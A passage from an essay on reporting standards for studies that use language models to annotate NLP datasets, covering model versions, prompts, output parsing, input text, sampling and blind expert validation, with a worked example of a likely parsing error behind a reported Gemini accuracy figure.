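*Who Annotates in NLP?* recommends that papers on machine annotation report the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, the text preparation, the sampling settings and the validation method. Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. The four datasets show why readers need these details and a few others.

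People should check the same model that made the published labels. If a smaller model did the final labelling, as with the web pages, it needs its own comparison with people. The version matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

Along with the full prompt, a paper should describe how a program read the model's answers and how many it could not read. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash under all three types of prompt, and suggest limited capacity and parsing problems as the cause. In their test set, 35 of the 647 sentences belong to the category "Others", which is also 5.41%. The program probably recorded every answer as "Others". If so, the score does not measure Gemini's accuracy, and a count of unreadable answers would have revealed the fault.

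Readers also need to know what text the model received, and the checkers should get the same text. In the biomedical study, GPT-4 received the whole section of a web page, while SOLAR received passages that a search program selected, so any difference between their labels could come from the text as well as the model. For relation labels, a checker who reads the full article may accept a relation that the source sentence does not state.

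The paper should explain how the team drew the sample and whether it includes pairs that the model labelled "no relation". It should also report how common each label is in the full dataset, so that readers can reweight the results.

At least two qualified people should label the sample without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The paper can then report their agreement with each other and with the model separately, as formal tests for replacing an annotator also require. For each relation on the list, it should also report how often the model assigned it, how often the experts did, and how often both assigned it to the same pair, so that readers can calculate precision, recall and kappa.

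The most useful thing to publish is the checked sample itself, with each person's original label beside the model's. The file is small even for a large dataset, and it lets others recalculate the agreement, look for shared errors and test a newer model on the same items.
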